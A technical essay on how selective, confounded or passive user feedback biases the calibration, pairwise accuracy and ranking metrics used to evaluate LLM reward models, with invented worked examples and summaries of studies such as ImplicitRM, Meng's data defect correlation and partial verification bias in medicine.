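Copying, sharing and similar actions cost users no extra effort, so developers can collect far more of them than ratings. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for training reward models on such data. They write the observed signal as

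copied = preference × reaction,

where preference is 1 if the user likes the response and reaction is 1 if she is disposed to act on her opinion. She copies the text only if both are 1. Three different situations produce a 0: she liked the response but didn't react, she disliked it and would have copied a better one, or she disliked it and would not have copied anything. Silence and dislike therefore look alike.

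According to the paper, people often copy good answers to factual questions but seldom copy open conversation, even when they enjoy it very much. The example below uses invented numbers to show the consequence.

| Type of prompt | Like the response | Copy it, among those who like it | Copied | Like it, among those who don't copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 80% | 50% | 40% | 67% |
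| Open conversation | 80% | 5% | 4% | 79% |

Users are as satisfied with the factual answers as with the others, and most of the silent users liked what they read. An analyst who counted silence as dislike would wrongly think that users were ten times as satisfied with the factual answers.

Thumbs ratings at least show who didn't rate, but with copying, the analyst can't tell whether a 0 is an unfavourable opinion or a missing one. A clinic that recorded only recoveries would have the same problem, because a blank could mean that the patient stayed ill or that she never came back.

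Copies can be used to estimate only the product of two probabilities, the probability that a user is satisfied and the probability that a satisfied user reacts. A copy rate of 40% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and half of those react, or that 50% are satisfied and 80% of those react. ImplicitRM estimates both probabilities from the text of the prompt and response. Wang and colleagues prove that its training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the hidden situations are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the method's formulas are symmetrical, so swapping the two estimates would fit the copies equally well. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a small set of explicit ratings.

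The method also assumes that users approve of what they copy. The paper mentions misclicks as an exception, and a programmer might also copy code just to find out whether it runs.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a response a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to the chatbot, the predicted rate correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. This shows that the model predicts reactions well, but a chatbot could raise its reaction rate either by pleasing more people or by getting more of the people it pleases to react. According to the paper, the reward model, used alone, would overweight a narrow quality, mainly a positive tone.

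### Treating the whole comparison as the treatment

For side-by-side comparisons, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define treatment more broadly. The treatment t is a prompt together with two responses, and the potential label L(t) is the label a particular rater would give if she saw them. She has a potential label for every possible comparison.

Their assumptions resemble the ones for patients. Consistency means that the recorded label equals L(t) for the comparison she actually saw. Unconfoundedness means that the comparisons raters get are unrelated to their potential labels. Positivity, or overlap, means that every comparison has some chance of appearing. Then

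P(first preferred | t was shown) = P(L(t) = first preferred),

so the people who judged t represent everyone who might have judged it.

Positivity can't hold literally, since no dataset could include every prompt with every possible pair of responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore propose a latent version, which applies to underlying features of the texts instead of their exact words. If raters care only about accuracy and length, the data need to cover the combinations of those two features, but not every wording.

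This version can fail too. Suppose the more accurate response in every labelled pair is also the longer one. A reward model that favours accuracy and one that favours length would then get the same score on the test set. To distinguish them, the test set would need pairs with a short accurate response and a long inaccurate one. An analyst can look for such gaps in features she has thought of, but she can't be sure she has thought of every feature raters care about.

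Unconfoundedness is doubtful when people write their own prompts, because their aims affect both what they ask and which answers they like. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are programmers and half are students. Programmers write 90% of the prompts about code, and students write 90% of the prompts about essays. Whatever the topic, programmers prefer the shorter of two responses 80% of the time, and students prefer it 30% of the time.

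The shorter response then wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the comparisons about code and 35% of those about essays. Preference for the shorter response depends only on the rater, but these figures make it look as if it depends on the topic. If the service assigned prompts to raters at random, the shorter response would win 55% of the time on both topics.

Whether 75% is wrong depends on the target distribution. If the same people keep asking the same kinds of question, 75% is the right prediction for code, and a reward model should get credit for making it. It becomes wrong if the company starts selling the chatbot to schools, where students asking about code prefer the shorter response only 30% of the time. In a confounded drug comparison, however, the difference between treated and untreated patients misstates the drug's effect even if doctors keep prescribing the same way.

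### Selection as missing data

An analyst could also describe the problem without treatments, by saying that some labels are missing. Ding and Li (2017) connect the two descriptions in *Causal Inference: A Missing Data Perspective*. Assigning a treatment hides one of each patient's potential outcomes, so that outcome is missing data. A simple randomised trial corresponds to data "missing completely at random". If the records include every confounder, the hidden outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that whether a value is missing depends only on what the analyst can see. Unrecorded confounding corresponds to data "missing not at random".

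For pairwise accuracy, each comparison in the target distribution has an agreement G, and the selection indicator S records whether somebody labelled it. Let W stand for the recorded features of a comparison, such as its topic and the language models that wrote the responses. If selection is unrelated to G among comparisons with the same W, then

E[G] = E[ E[G | S = 1, W] ].

The analyst computes accuracy separately for each kind of labelled comparison, then averages the results, weighting each kind by its share of the target distribution.

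The formula for a patient's benefit is the difference between two averages, m1 − m0, but the formula for a reward model has only one term, since nobody needs to know how well the model agrees with a label that doesn't exist. This makes overlap easier to satisfy. Every kind of comparison needs some chance of being labelled, but developers can safely label all the comparisons of one kind, whereas a drug study fails if doctors treat every patient of one kind.

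Ding and Li point out that a patient's two outcomes never appear together, so the data contain no information about how they are associated. This was one of the objections to the c-for-benefit. Pairwise accuracy avoids the problem because each comparison has only one G, which a single label can reveal.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) had already brought the two views together for film ratings. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so the missing ratings differ from the recorded ones. The paper estimates how accurate a set of predicted ratings is, which is a missing-data problem, and how much people would enjoy the films a new system recommended, which is a causal one. It uses the same estimator for both, dividing each observed term by its probability of being observed and then averaging over all pairs of users and films. This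 works because the paper assumes that each user has one fixed rating for each film, however she came to watch it.

Similarly, the two views agree about reward models if selecting a comparison for labelling reveals a judgement without changing it, and if the target distribution of prompts, responses and raters is fixed in advance. "No unrecorded confounders" and "missing at random" are then the same assumption, which leads to the formula above.

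The causal and missing-data views differ on the programmers and students. In the causal framework, a programmer's opinion of two essays is an unobserved potential label. If programmers seldom ask about essays, such opinions are rare in the target distribution, so an analyst who takes the missing-data view may not need them. The views also differ for single ratings, where estimating a benefit requires the average rating of both responses.

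In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues apply the missing-data approach to reward models. Users tend to comment on responses they feel strongly about, so they weight each piece of feedback by the inverse of the probability that it would be given. The weights remove the bias only if the recorded features account for the link between opinion and feedback. For example, if two users read the same text and only the annoyed one clicks, a probability calculated from the text can't correct for the difference between them.

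### The sign of a difference and its size

Even when the choice of response is clearly a treatment, the analogy is limited. C_b ranks people by how much they benefit, while pairwise accuracy checks only the sign of the difference between responses to the same prompt and doesn't compare prompts with each other.

Suppose a chatbot can write either a quick response or a slow, careful one. For three equally common prompts, the table shows how much higher people would rate the careful response, and what two reward models predict. Assume the labels always favour the response with the higher rating.

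| Prompt | True gain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check my spelling | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Suggest a recipe | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Explain this contract | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 100% | 33% |
| C_b | | −0.80 | 0.31 |

Model A picks the better response every time. But if the service could write only one careful response for every two prompts, choosing prompts at random would work better than following Model A, which would direct the effort to spelling. Model B ranks the prompts perfectly but picks the worse response for two of the three. Adding the same amount to every predicted gain can change the accuracy but not C_b, while multiplying each prompt's predicted gain by a different positive number can change C_b but not the accuracy.

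A comparison label also doesn't record how much better the winner was. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) defines treatment effects for such cases by whether one outcome beats another, not by how much. Ignoring the size of the difference can reverse the conclusion about which response is better. A response that is one point better nine times in ten and twenty points worse the other time will win 90% of comparisons, although its average rating is 1.1 points lower.

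Developers sometimes do need to compare responses to different prompts, for instance when they pick the best responses from a large pool as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested reward models on this task with 1,123 prompts and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. At the larger of two model sizes, the version with the highest pairwise accuracy (0.761) selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by a version with an accuracy of 0.753. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can change which responses are selected, but it leaves the margins, and therefore pairwise accuracy and C_b, unchanged. Picking responses by score is like treating the patients who would be healthiest on the drug, who need not be the ones who gain most from it.

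## Does the same bias arise for reward models?

The same bias arises when each user rates one response, and the formulas for patients apply unchanged. When raters compare two responses, a labelled comparison has no missing outcome, so the error has a different formula. Accuracy and calibration can still be wrong if people label some kinds of comparison more often than others.

### One response, one rating

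Suppose a chatbot can answer tax questions in detail or concisely, and users choose the style in their settings. Half the users are experts and half are laypeople.

| | Get detailed answers | Satisfied if detailed | Satisfied if concise | True gain from detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 60% | 40% | +0.20 |
| Lay users | 20% | 70% | 80% | −0.10 |

Detail raises satisfaction by 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 on average, but in the company's records it appears to lower satisfaction. Experts make up 80% of the people who see detailed answers, and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 62% of that group are satisfied. Lay users make up 80% of those who see concise answers, and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 72% of that group are satisfied. The naive estimate of the gain from detail is therefore −0.10, and its bias is −0.15. The estimate is too low because experts are harder to please with either style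 and see most of the detailed answers.

A reward model that predicts a gain of 0.05 from detailed answers is correct but fails a calibration check on these records. A model trained on the same records would predict −0.10 and pass, like the predictor h4 that Xia and colleagues built from confounded clinic data. A company that relied on this second model would give everyone concise answers and satisfy 60% of its users, although detailed answers would satisfy 65%.

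To see what happens to C_b, suppose the data also include as many coding questions as tax questions. For coding questions, the service picks the style by coin flip, and detail raises satisfaction by 0.15. If the reward model predicts both gains correctly, it ranks coding questions above tax questions. The two predictions are equally common, so η is 0.5 for the lower one and 1.5 for the higher one.

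| | Average gain | Gain from following the model | C_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Naive | 0.025 | 0.0875 | 0.71 |

The confounding makes the model look badly calibrated on tax questions, but more than three times as good as it is at choosing which questions should get a detailed answer. The second error fits the rule for C_b, because the bias is negative and falls on the prompts with the lower prediction, so it shrinks the average gain much more than the gain from following the model. Both errors would disappear if the service also chose the style by coin flip for tax questions.

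### The error in pairwise accuracy

For side-by-side comparisons, the error follows from the agreement G and the selection indicator S, which is 1 for a labelled pair. Observed accuracy is the average of G among labelled pairs. The product S × G is 1 only for a labelled pair on which the rater and the model agree, so

observed accuracy = E[S × G] / P(S = 1).

The covariance of S and G is defined as E[S × G] − P(S = 1) × E[G], and E[G] is the true accuracy. Substituting gives

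observed accuracy = true accuracy + Cov(S, G) / P(S = 1).

The covariance is positive if people are more likely to label the pairs that the model gets right. It is zero if labelling is unrelated to whether the model gets a pair right. In that case, even a small set of labels that looks unrepresentative gives the correct accuracy on average.

Calibration needs the same formula at each level of confidence. Define the model's confidence in a pair as sigmoid(|margin|), the probability it gives to the response it scores higher. The model is calibrated if raters agree with it that often at every level. Repeating the derivation for pairs with the same confidence gives

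observed agreement = true agreement + Cov(S, G | confidence) / P(S = 1 | confidence).

The two errors are related, because a covariance always splits into a part within groups and a part between them:

Cov(S, G) = E[Cov(S, G | confidence)] + Cov(labelling rate, true agreement),

where the last two quantities are averages at each level of confidence. The within-group part comes from the errors in the calibration curve. The between-group part affects accuracy alone. A developer can therefore find that accuracy is wrong while the calibration curve is right, or the reverse. For example, suppose two equally common groups of pairs have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, both correct, and raters label them equally often. If hidden selection made the observed agreement 0.95 and 0.55, the calibration curve would be wrong at both points and the observed accuracy would still be 0.75, which is correct.

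### How much a weak correlation can do

Survey statisticians know this error in another form. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from the same covariance formula for a survey in which some people respond and others don't. The covariance equals the correlation ρ between S and G times their two standard deviations. If f is the share of pairs with a label, the standard deviation of S is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives

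error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × (standard deviation of G).

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The formula is exact and needs no assumptions about how people came to respond, provided their recorded answers can be trusted.

Suppose users label 1% of the 100 million comparisons in a chatbot's target distribution, the reward model's true accuracy is 0.75 (so G has a standard deviation of 0.433), and ρ is 0.005. The error is then 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.433 = 0.022, and the observed accuracy is 0.772. A conventional 95% interval based on the million labels would extend only about 0.0008 either side of 0.772, so it would fall well above the true accuracy.

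The correlation here can't exceed 0.058, the value it would take if users labelled only pairs that the model gets right, so 0.005 is less negligible than it sounds. At 0.005, users label 1.03% of the pairs the model gets right and 0.91% of those it gets wrong, a difference too small for anyone to notice in a chatbot's logs.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen labels that would be equally accurate. It is approximately

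f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ².

The million labels give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 random labels. If ρ stayed at 0.005, the developer would need labels for 20 million comparisons, 20% of the total, to match a random sample of 10,000. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

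Analysts who reweight their data often report a different effective sample size, Kish's, which measures the precision lost by weighting some people more than others. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this figure doesn't account for selection bias that remains after weighting. A developer could report an effective sample of 800,000 labels by Kish's formula when the remaining bias reduces it to the equivalent of 400.

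### Selection on the score

Suppose a developer wants to save money and mostly sends raters the pairs on which the reward model is confident. The model has two confidence levels and is calibrated at both.

| Confidence | Share of all pairs | True agreement | Labelling rate | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.9 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.6 | 20% | 20% |

The true accuracy is 0.75, but the observed accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. The covariance formula gives the same error of 0.09, because the covariance is 0.045 and half of all pairs get a label (0.045 / 0.5 = 0.09). If the developer had instead sent raters mostly uncertain pairs, as is common when labels are meant to improve a model, the labeling rates would be reversed and the observed accuracy would be 0.66.

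The calibration curve is correct in both cases. Among pairs with a confidence of 0.9, the labelled ones are no different from the rest, so raters agree with the model on 90% of them. But a summary of the curve can mislead. If the model's confidence were 0.7 instead of 0.6 for the less certain pairs, its average calibration error would be 0.05 over all pairs but only 0.02 over the labelled ones.

The calibration curve is also unbiased only for the model whose confidence determined which pairs were labelled. Suppose the developer reuses these labels to test a new model, which picks the same winner in every pair but always has a confidence of 0.75. The new model is calibrated, since its true accuracy is 0.75, but it looks underconfident because raters agree with it on 84% of the labelled pairs. This bias arises because the old model's confidence affects both labelling and agreement, and the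 new model's scores don't reflect it.

Doctors have long known a version of this problem. Patients with a positive result on a cheap test are more likely to get the invasive test that settles the diagnosis, so the cheap test is judged on a selected group. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) analyzes data on a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Of the 2,688 patients who had the scan, only 471 went on to have angiography, the definitive test. Angiography was performed on 30% of the patients with a positive scan and 3% of those with a negative one.

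| | Verified patients only | Corrected for selection on the scan result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: diseased patients with a positive scan | 0.975 | 0.819 |
| Specificity: healthy patients with a negative scan | 0.144 | 0.592 |
| Positive scans that were right | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| Negative scans that were right | 0.886 | 0.886 |

The last two rows correspond to the calibration curve because each describes patients with the same scan result. The correction does not change them. The scan's overall accuracy, calculated from the same counts, corresponds to pairwise accuracy. It is 0.50 among the verified patients and 0.66 after the correction. In this example, selection on the result made the scan look worse because doctors mostly verified positive scans, which were wrong more often than negative ones.

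### Selection on a hidden variable

Suppose the reward model has a confidence of 0.7 on every pair, and the rater's background affects both how often she labels and how often she agrees.

| Rater | Share of all pairs | True agreement | Labelling rate | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50% | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Lay users | 50% | 0.9 | 80% | 80% |

Raters as a whole would agree with the model on 70% of pairs, so it is calibrated. Among the labelled pairs, they agree on 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82%, so the measured accuracy is 12 percentage points too high and the model looks underconfident.

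A developer might respond by training the model on these labels until it reports a confidence of 0.82. The model would then pass a calibration check on any number of new labels from the same users, but would still be overconfident by 0.12 for the users as a whole. The same problem arises with h4.

With two groups, the error in accuracy is

share of group 1 × share of group 2 × difference in labelling rates × difference in agreement / overall labelling rate.

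Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.12. The error would be zero if experts and lay users agreed with the model equally often, or if they labelled at the same rate. The error in the first lung example was also a product of two differences.

The arithmetic is the same when selection depends on the score, but the developer can detect that selection. She can compute the model's confidence for every pair, labelled or not, so she can plot the labelling rate against confidence and see that it rises from 20% to 80%. In the second example, that plot wouldn't reveal the selection, because every pair has the same confidence. Meng points out that a sample can't reveal its own ρ, since everyone in it responded. The developer would need to know who the raters are, or to get labels from people who don't usually give them.

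There is some evidence that agreement varies with the rater. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven open reward models to score each possible answer to questions from US opinion surveys, converted the scores into a distribution over the answers, and compared that distribution with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models tended to match the same groups best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings of the groups. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education.

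These are answers to survey questions, which may be weak evidence of whether people prefer one explanation of a tax rule to another. How closely a model matched people also depended more on the model than on the group. The study makes a hidden rater type plausible but gives no reason to expect a gap as large as the one between 0.5 and 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a more direct reason for a gap in their example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like detail that other users might not want.

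The hidden variable can also be a property of the response pair. Suppose that one response is clearly better in half the pairs, and raters agree with the model on 90% of these. In the other half, the responses are close, and raters agree with the model on 50%. If users label pairs mainly when the difference is obvious, the table above applies with "clear" and "close" pairs in place of lay users and experts. The model's accuracy measured on these labels is then too high, even if all users are alike.

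### When the better model loses

The bias can affect two reward models differently, so it matters even to a developer who only wants to choose between them. Suppose the labelling rates are still 20% for experts and 80% for lay users.

| | Agreement, experts | Agreement, lay users | True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

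Model A is better by 5 points on the target distribution, but Model B looks better by 10 points in the labeled data. Model A leads by 30 points among experts and trails by 20 among lay users, so the two models tie when experts supply 40% of the labels, and Model B looks better when they supply less. Experts make up half of the target distribution, so a fairly mild imbalance in who supplies the labels would be enough to reverse the ranking.

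Subtracting one accuracy formula from the other shows when the comparison is safe:

error in the difference = Cov(S, G_A − G_B) / P(S = 1).

G_A and G_B are the two models' agreements on the same pair. They are equal whenever both models pick the same winner, so only the pairs on which the models disagree can decide their order. Too many or too few of those pairs would exaggerate or shrink the gap between the models, but the order reverses only if the labels misrepresent which model raters side with when the two disagree. Rater type alone can cause that only if each model suits some types of rater better than the other does. Elle's finding that reward models tend to match the same groups is therefore mildly reassuring, because shared leanings would inflate or deflate all the models' scores together.

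Reversals do occur in recommendation systems, where the system already in use determines what people see and therefore rate. In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021) used music ratings from Yahoo!. The data also included 5,400 users' ratings of ten randomly chosen songs each. They scored each recommendation model by how highly it ranked the songs people liked, with 1 as the best possible score.

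| Test ratings | BPR | MF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings, all songs | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| Ordinary ratings, five heavily rated songs | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| Ordinary ratings, the other songs | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Ratings of randomly chosen songs | 0.169 | 0.172 |

BPR and MF are two standard methods of predicting what a user will like. BPR did better on the ordinary ratings because of five of the 1,000 songs, which supplied 8% of the test ratings. MF did better on randomly chosen songs. Both overall differences were statistically significant but tiny, and the researchers picked this pair to illustrate the problem, so their comparison of all 104 models is more informative. The rank correlation between the ordinary and random tests was 0.62 for the Yahoo! data, so the two tests ranked roughly one pair of models in five in opposite orders. In a smaller dataset of coat ratings, the correlation was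 0.20, or roughly two pairs in five.

### Passive signals

If a copy proves that the user liked the response, as Wang and colleagues assume, the copy rate at any prediction is the share of users who liked the response minus the share who liked it and didn't copy it:

observed rate = true satisfaction − P(liked but not copied).

So if an analyst counts silence as dislike, the calibration curve can only be too low. In the invented example from the previous section, users copy only 40% of the responses to factual questions and 4% of those in open conversation. A reward model that correctly predicts satisfaction of 0.8 for both therefore appears to overestimate it by 0.40 and 0.76.

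The error in discrimination depends on whether users react equally often to different kinds of response. Suppose factual and conversational prompts are equally common, and a model scores every factual answer above every conversational one. Its scores are unrelated to satisfaction, so its true c-statistic is 0.5. But users copy factual answers more often, so 91% of the copied responses are factual, compared with 38% of the others. The model's c-statistic for predicting copies is therefore 0.76, which overstates how well it predicts satisfaction.

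If satisfied users copied every kind of response at the same rate, the copied responses would be a representative sample of the liked ones. The uncopied responses would include both liked and disliked ones, which would pull the c-statistic towards 0.5. For example, if 80% of users are satisfied and half of those users copy the response, two thirds of the uncopied responses are ones the user liked. A model with a true c-statistic of 0.8 would then score 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.6. The same formula applies to every model, so the better model would still score higher.

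These calculations take what each user sees as given. If users choose which chatbot they talk to, the confounding from the first example also applies.

### When the opinion decides who responds

Whether people respond may also depend on the opinion that the label would record. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 messages that users sent after a chatbot's response. The messages came from WildChat, a large public collection. About 82% expressed no opinion of the response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

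Complaints therefore outnumbered praise by 17 to 1. If users were satisfied with half of the responses, dissatisfied users would be 17 times as likely to say so. If they were satisfied with 80%, dissatisfied users would be 68 times as likely. We can't tell from the messages which is closer, because both would produce the same counts. The counts also depend on what qualifies as an opinion. *WildFeedback* (2024), which also used WildChat, found 27,711 messages expressing dissatisfaction and 8,186 expressing satisfaction, a ratio of about 3 to 1. It counted "thank you" as satisfaction and "revise it" as dissatisfaction.

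When the opinion is the only thing that affects whether a user responds, the error takes a simple form. Write the satisfaction rate as odds, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. Then

odds among those who respond = true odds × (response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users).

Suppose 2% of satisfied users and 8% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Satisfied users are then a quarter as likely to leave one, so a true satisfaction rate of 80% appears as 50% in the ratings, and 50% appears as 20%. Judged against these ratings, a calibrated reward model seems too optimistic at every prediction strictly between 0% and 100%.

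This kind of selection does not bias the c-statistic. The c-statistic compares the scores of a random liked response and a random disliked one, and the rated responses include a representative sample of each. Selection on the score distorts measures of ranking, such as the c-statistic, but does not change the calibration curve.

Pairwise accuracy has no such protection if people respond because they disagree with the model. Suppose a chatbot writes two responses, shows the one its reward model scores higher, and lets users swap to the other and say which was better. Users leave a verdict 20% of the time when they agree with the model's choice and 60% of the time when they disagree. If the model's true accuracy is 0.75, the odds that a user agrees with it are 3 to 1. But users are three times as likely to respond when they disagree, so the odds among the labelled pairs are 1 to 1, and the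 measured accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The correction above for the heart scan data assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, doctors chose whom to verify without regard to the disease. But a doctor may notice signs of disease that never reach the records. Arifin and Yusof also apply a method that allows verification to depend on the disease. It estimates the share of positive scans that were right at 0.655 instead of 0.457, and the share of negative scans that were right at 0.702 instead of 0.886. Both shares can be estimated without bias from the verified patients if verification depends only on the scan result, but those estimates may be biased if it also depends on the disease. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because nobody verified whether the remaining patients had the disease.

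Some labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to selection. Peng and colleagues found that users sometimes complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Labelling every conversation wouldn't help, because the complaints would remain, and Meng's formula doesn't cover answers that can't be trusted. Relatively few such labels can affect a reward model. When Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 of them in a training set of 186,000, their smaller reward model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test pairs that called for one, compared with 28.5% without the correction. These complaints count as errors if the reward model is meant to judge how the chatbot should behave, but not if it is meant to predict what users like.

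### The errors by design

In the table, "ranking" means C_b for the gain from one response over another, pairwise accuracy for comparisons, and the c-statistic for passive signals and for ratings that depend on opinion.

| Design | Source of non-randomness | Effect on calibration | Effect on accuracy or ranking | When the bias vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response rated | Users' traits affect which response they see and how they rate | Moves the curve by the average bias at each prediction | C_b can rise or fall | The service assigns responses at random |
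| Pairs, selection on the score | Raters see more pairs at some levels of confidence | None on the curve | Too high if confident pairs dominate a calibrated model's labels, too low if uncertain ones do | The labelling rate is the same at every confidence |
| Pairs, selection on a hidden variable | Rater type or clarity of the choice affects both labelling and agreement | Wrong wherever the variable has both effects at the same confidence | Wrong in either direction, and can reverse the order of two models | The variable affects only labelling or only agreement |
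| Passive signal | Satisfied users don't always react | Too low if silence counts as dislike | Can reward a model for predicting reactions | For calibration, every satisfied user reacts. For the order of models, satisfied users react equally often to every kind of response |
| Rating left or withheld because of the opinion | Satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates | Too low at every prediction if complaints are likelier, too high if praise is | None on the c-statistic if nothing else affects who responds | Both groups respond at the same rate |

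## What do experiments show about reward models scored on selected outputs?

Experiments show that a reward model's accuracy can change greatly depending on which responses and raters are in the test set. Few of these experiments involve confounding by a trait of the rater. Most vary something the developer can see, usually which language model wrote the responses.

Researchers can measure the error in a score only if they know the correct score, so several of these studies start with complete labels and simulate the selection.

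### Selected labels in medicine

The most direct test of the scores themselves concerns clinical models. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates in the Presence of Label Selection*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated five scenarios that differed in which patients' outcomes were recorded. They compared a model's scores on the patients with recorded outcomes to its scores on all patients.

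Measures of discrimination could be misleading when patients' characteristics affected who had a recorded outcome, and measures of calibration were wrong when the outcome itself affected recording. These results match the formulas in the previous section for selection on the score and on the opinion, respectively. Inverse probability weights recovered the correct scores as long as the researchers specified the selection probabilities correctly.

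They also trained three models to flag laboratory tests that were unlikely to be useful, and simulated doctors cancelling the flagged tests. The AUC on the remaining tests was too low by up to 20%. For example, suppose a calibrated model gives half of all tests a 5% chance of an abnormal result and the other half a 50% chance. Its AUC on all the tests is 0.78. If doctors cancel 90% of the low-scoring tests, the AUC on the rest is 0.57, because nearly all of them have the same score. The model is as good as before, but a hospital that monitored the AUC might switch it off.

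Pairwise accuracy falls for a similar reason when a developer sends raters mostly uncertain pairs.

### Prompts that go with the rater's aims

For reward models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar come closest to an experiment on confounding. They controlled how closely a rater's objective was tied to the type of prompt. When the two were completely tied, the reward model was highly accurate on test examples with the same pairing of objective and prompt type. On examples with the opposite pairing, its accuracy was just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

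If each type of prompt always comes with one objective, a reward model can predict the labels from the prompt type without learning how the objective affects them. This failure can't be detected on a test set with the same pairing. If half the comparisons in the target distribution broke the pairing, and the model got 55% of those right, its true accuracy would be at most (100% + 55%) / 2 = 77.5%, even if it made no mistakes on the other half.

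This is confounding in the same sense as for patients, but the researchers created the link between objectives and prompts and knew each rater's objective, so they could separate the matching examples from the mismatched ones. A developer who never recorded the objectives could not do this and would see only the high score. The experiment shows that the error can be large, but it does not measure the error for real users, whose aims are seldom so perfectly tied to their prompts.

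Accuracy fell less when the association was weaker. In an experiment with UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set a correlation of 0.6 in the data. Accuracy was 67.8% on test examples from the same distribution and 59.7% on examples from outside it, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by almost half, from 17.8 points to 9.7. Accuracy could fall in the same way whether the correlation came from who was asking or from how somebody had paired the responses, so this gap alone isn't evidence of a hidden confounder.

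In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of responses to test how much a preference can depend on the person. Each question came with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators then rated how well the responses met the user's wishes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Responses that followed the list averaged at least 4.84, and those that avoided it averaged no more than 1.49.

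The reward models saw the question and the responses but not the user's history. The best of them, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picked it only 67% to 72% of the time. Skywork leads the published results for *RewardBench 2* with 84%, although there it has to pick the one right response out of four.

Even these figures may slightly overstate how well the models do. Ma and colleagues describe the two responses as equally good apart from how well they fit the user's wishes, but annotators rated the rejected ones lower for general helpfulness (4.30 against 4.97 for questions on society and culture). A model could use that difference to pick the right response without knowing anything about the user.

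Every pair in this test has a label, so the test doesn't demonstrate selection bias. It suggests that agreement with a reward model can vary with a trait missing from the model's inputs, but it has no data on whether people with that trait label more or fewer comparisons than others.

### Silence that hides satisfaction

In their ImplicitRM experiments, Wang and colleagues simulated passive feedback, such as copying, using three datasets with explicit ratings. They counted ratings above the median as satisfaction, though the ratings in the third dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, concern how harmful a response is. They then hid some of the satisfaction from the training data, to mimic real logs in which some satisfied users give no feedback.

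The test set kept its true labels. The table shows how well four of the methods predicted them, measured by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: count silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Simple propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other methods compared | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
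| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Simple propensity weighting did worse than naive training on HelpSteer and hardly better on the other two datasets, because it still counted silence as dislike. Weighting can make the users who react represent those who don't, but only if the recorded labels are right, since changing the weight of a wrong label doesn't correct it.

R-squared measures calibration and ranking together, so the low scores for naive training may not mean that it ranks responses poorly. Suppose users like half of all responses and copy half of the ones they like. A model that identified exactly which responses users liked, but learned its probabilities from the copies, would predict 0.5 for the liked responses and 0 for the rest. Its ranking would be perfect, but its R-squared would be only 0.5. If users copied only a tenth of the responses they liked, its R-squared would be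 −0.62.

But naive training probably harmed more than calibration in the experiment. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train a chatbot, then tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Another language model judged 84% of the chatbot's responses safe with the naive reward model and 93% with ImplicitRM. A difference in calibration alone would be unlikely to cause this gap, since halving every score, for example, wouldn't change which response scores highest.

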